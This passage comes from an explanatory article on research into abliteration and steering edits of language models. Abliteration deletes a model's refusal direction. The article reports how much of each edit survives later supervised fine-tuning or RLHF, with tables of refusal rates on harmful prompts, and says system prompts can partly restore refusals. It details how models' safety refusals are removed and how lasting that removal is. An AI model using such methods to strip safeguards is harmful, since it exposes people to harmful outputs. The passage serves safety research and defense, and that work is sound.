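The table shows the share of 100 harmful prompts that each version refused, as judged by another language model. The last column is a control, a model given the same supervised fine-tuning without being edited first.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Supervised only |
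|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 94% |

To express how much of the edit's effect remained, they compute

share kept = (original − after training) / (original − edited)

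After supervised fine-tuning, the edit to Llama 3 8B kept (98 − 45) / (98 − 4), or 56%, of its effect. The average over the five models was 31%, a loss of 69%. After RLHF, the loss was only 2%.

Some of the edit's effect probably survived training in SOLAR. The edited model refused slightly more after training than the original model did, but the same training raised refusals in the unedited SOLAR to 79%, 17 points above the edited model. In Qwen3, the gap was 12 points.

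The supervised data contained only 260 examples of refusals. If these examples brought the model's refusals back, anyone who fine-tunes an abliterated model on ordinary public data may partly undo the abliteration by accident. But Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals in the data, so they can't show that these examples were the cause.

They also warn against reading the results as a comparison of two training methods, since the data and settings differed. One plausible reason for the difference in results is that reinforcement learning works only with answers the model produces. An edited model that refuses 1% of harmful prompts rarely produces a refusal for the reward model to score, whereas supervised training includes refusals in its examples. The RLHF runs also had fewer steps and a learning rate a tenth as high.

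### The edit for shorter answers

The second edit strengthened a direction instead of deleting one. Glass and colleagues compared activations on the same prompts with and without a request for a very brief answer, and amplified the difference. They searched for a separate strength for each layer, because doubling the signal along this direction in every layer made the models' output degenerate. They then measured the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 prompts that all included the request for brevity, so the original models already gave fairly short answers and the edit made them shorter.

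| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | RLHF only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 95.9 |

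RLHF again left the edit's effect in place. RLHF alone shortened the answers by only about 12 tokens on average, so it does not explain the result. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models kept the full effect, Qwen3 lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it.

Glass and colleagues argue that refusals came back more than long answers did because the supervised data contain examples that directly oppose the refusal edit but few that oppose the brevity edit. The averages fit this explanation, but SOLAR does not, since its answers returned to full length with little in the data to push them there. The researchers also did not measure how supervised fine-tuning alone changes answer length, so the training itself could account for part of the brevity edit's apparent survival in the Llama models.

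### How a behavior can return while the edit stays

One might expect that training restored the refusals by putting the deleted weights back. To check, Glass and colleagues compared two changes to the edited matrices. E is the change that the edit made, and U is the change that training made afterward. The share of the edit that training reversed is

reversed = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Suppose the edit changed two weights by (−3, −4). If training then changes them by (0.3, 0.4), it has reversed 10% of the edit. If training changes them by (0.4, −0.3), a change of the same size, it has reversed nothing, because that change is at right angles to the edit.

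Across all 20 runs, training reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and 0.79% at most. The maximum came from SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning, the same run in which refusals recovered most. A second measure, how strongly the matrices again write along the deleted direction, never exceeded 2% of what the edit had removed. It did not correlate significantly with how much of the behavior came back.

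Training changed the matrices about three times as much along the edited direction as along a random one. But in the models with full deletion, what the matrices newly wrote along that direction depended on almost entirely different inputs than before (the cosine similarity between the two patterns was 0.071), and the original link between a harmful request and the direction stayed cut.

The refusals must therefore have come back another way. In the earlier example with signals of 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 5, deleting the first signal left a total of 3. If training then raises the second signal from 2 to 4.5, the total is 5.5 and the model refuses again, even though the first signal is still zero. An edited model can relearn refusal this way because it may still represent a request as harmful after losing the direction that turned this into a refusal. Defenses such as ReFAT deliberately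 train a model to refuse without relying on that direction.

Glass and colleagues did not trace the new route to refusal. They measured only the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers, so changes in the matrices that read from the residual stream could be responsible. They expect that deleting the same direction again would no longer stop the refusals, but they did not test this.

In some edited models, a system prompt can bring back refusals without any training. Arditi and colleagues gave an edited Llama 2 7B twelve system prompts, and it carried out an average of 30.0% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. An edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. When they gave Qwen the safety instructions that Meta wrote for Llama 2, its rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5%. The wording of Meta's prompt therefore explains little of the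 difference by itself, and Llama 2 may follow its system prompt more closely. Each model's edited weights were the same under every prompt, which again suggests that the edit removes one mechanism of refusal and leaves others intact.

These results don't show that fine-tuning is more permanent, since Glass and colleagues did not include models that had acquired the same behavior through training. Trained behavior can also be easy to undo. Arditi and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model to be less toxic and then reversed the change by scaling a small number of its MLP weights. Compression might also matter, since many people compress a model before they share it. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Glass and colleagues, found that storing weights at lower precision can bring back knowledge that training had removed. Whether it can also bring back refusals that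 a direct edit removed is still untested.

The same uncertainty affects developers who use direct edits to make a model safer. Even if the edit is intact in the weights, the model may no longer behave as intended, so Glass and colleagues advise retesting its behavior after any further training.
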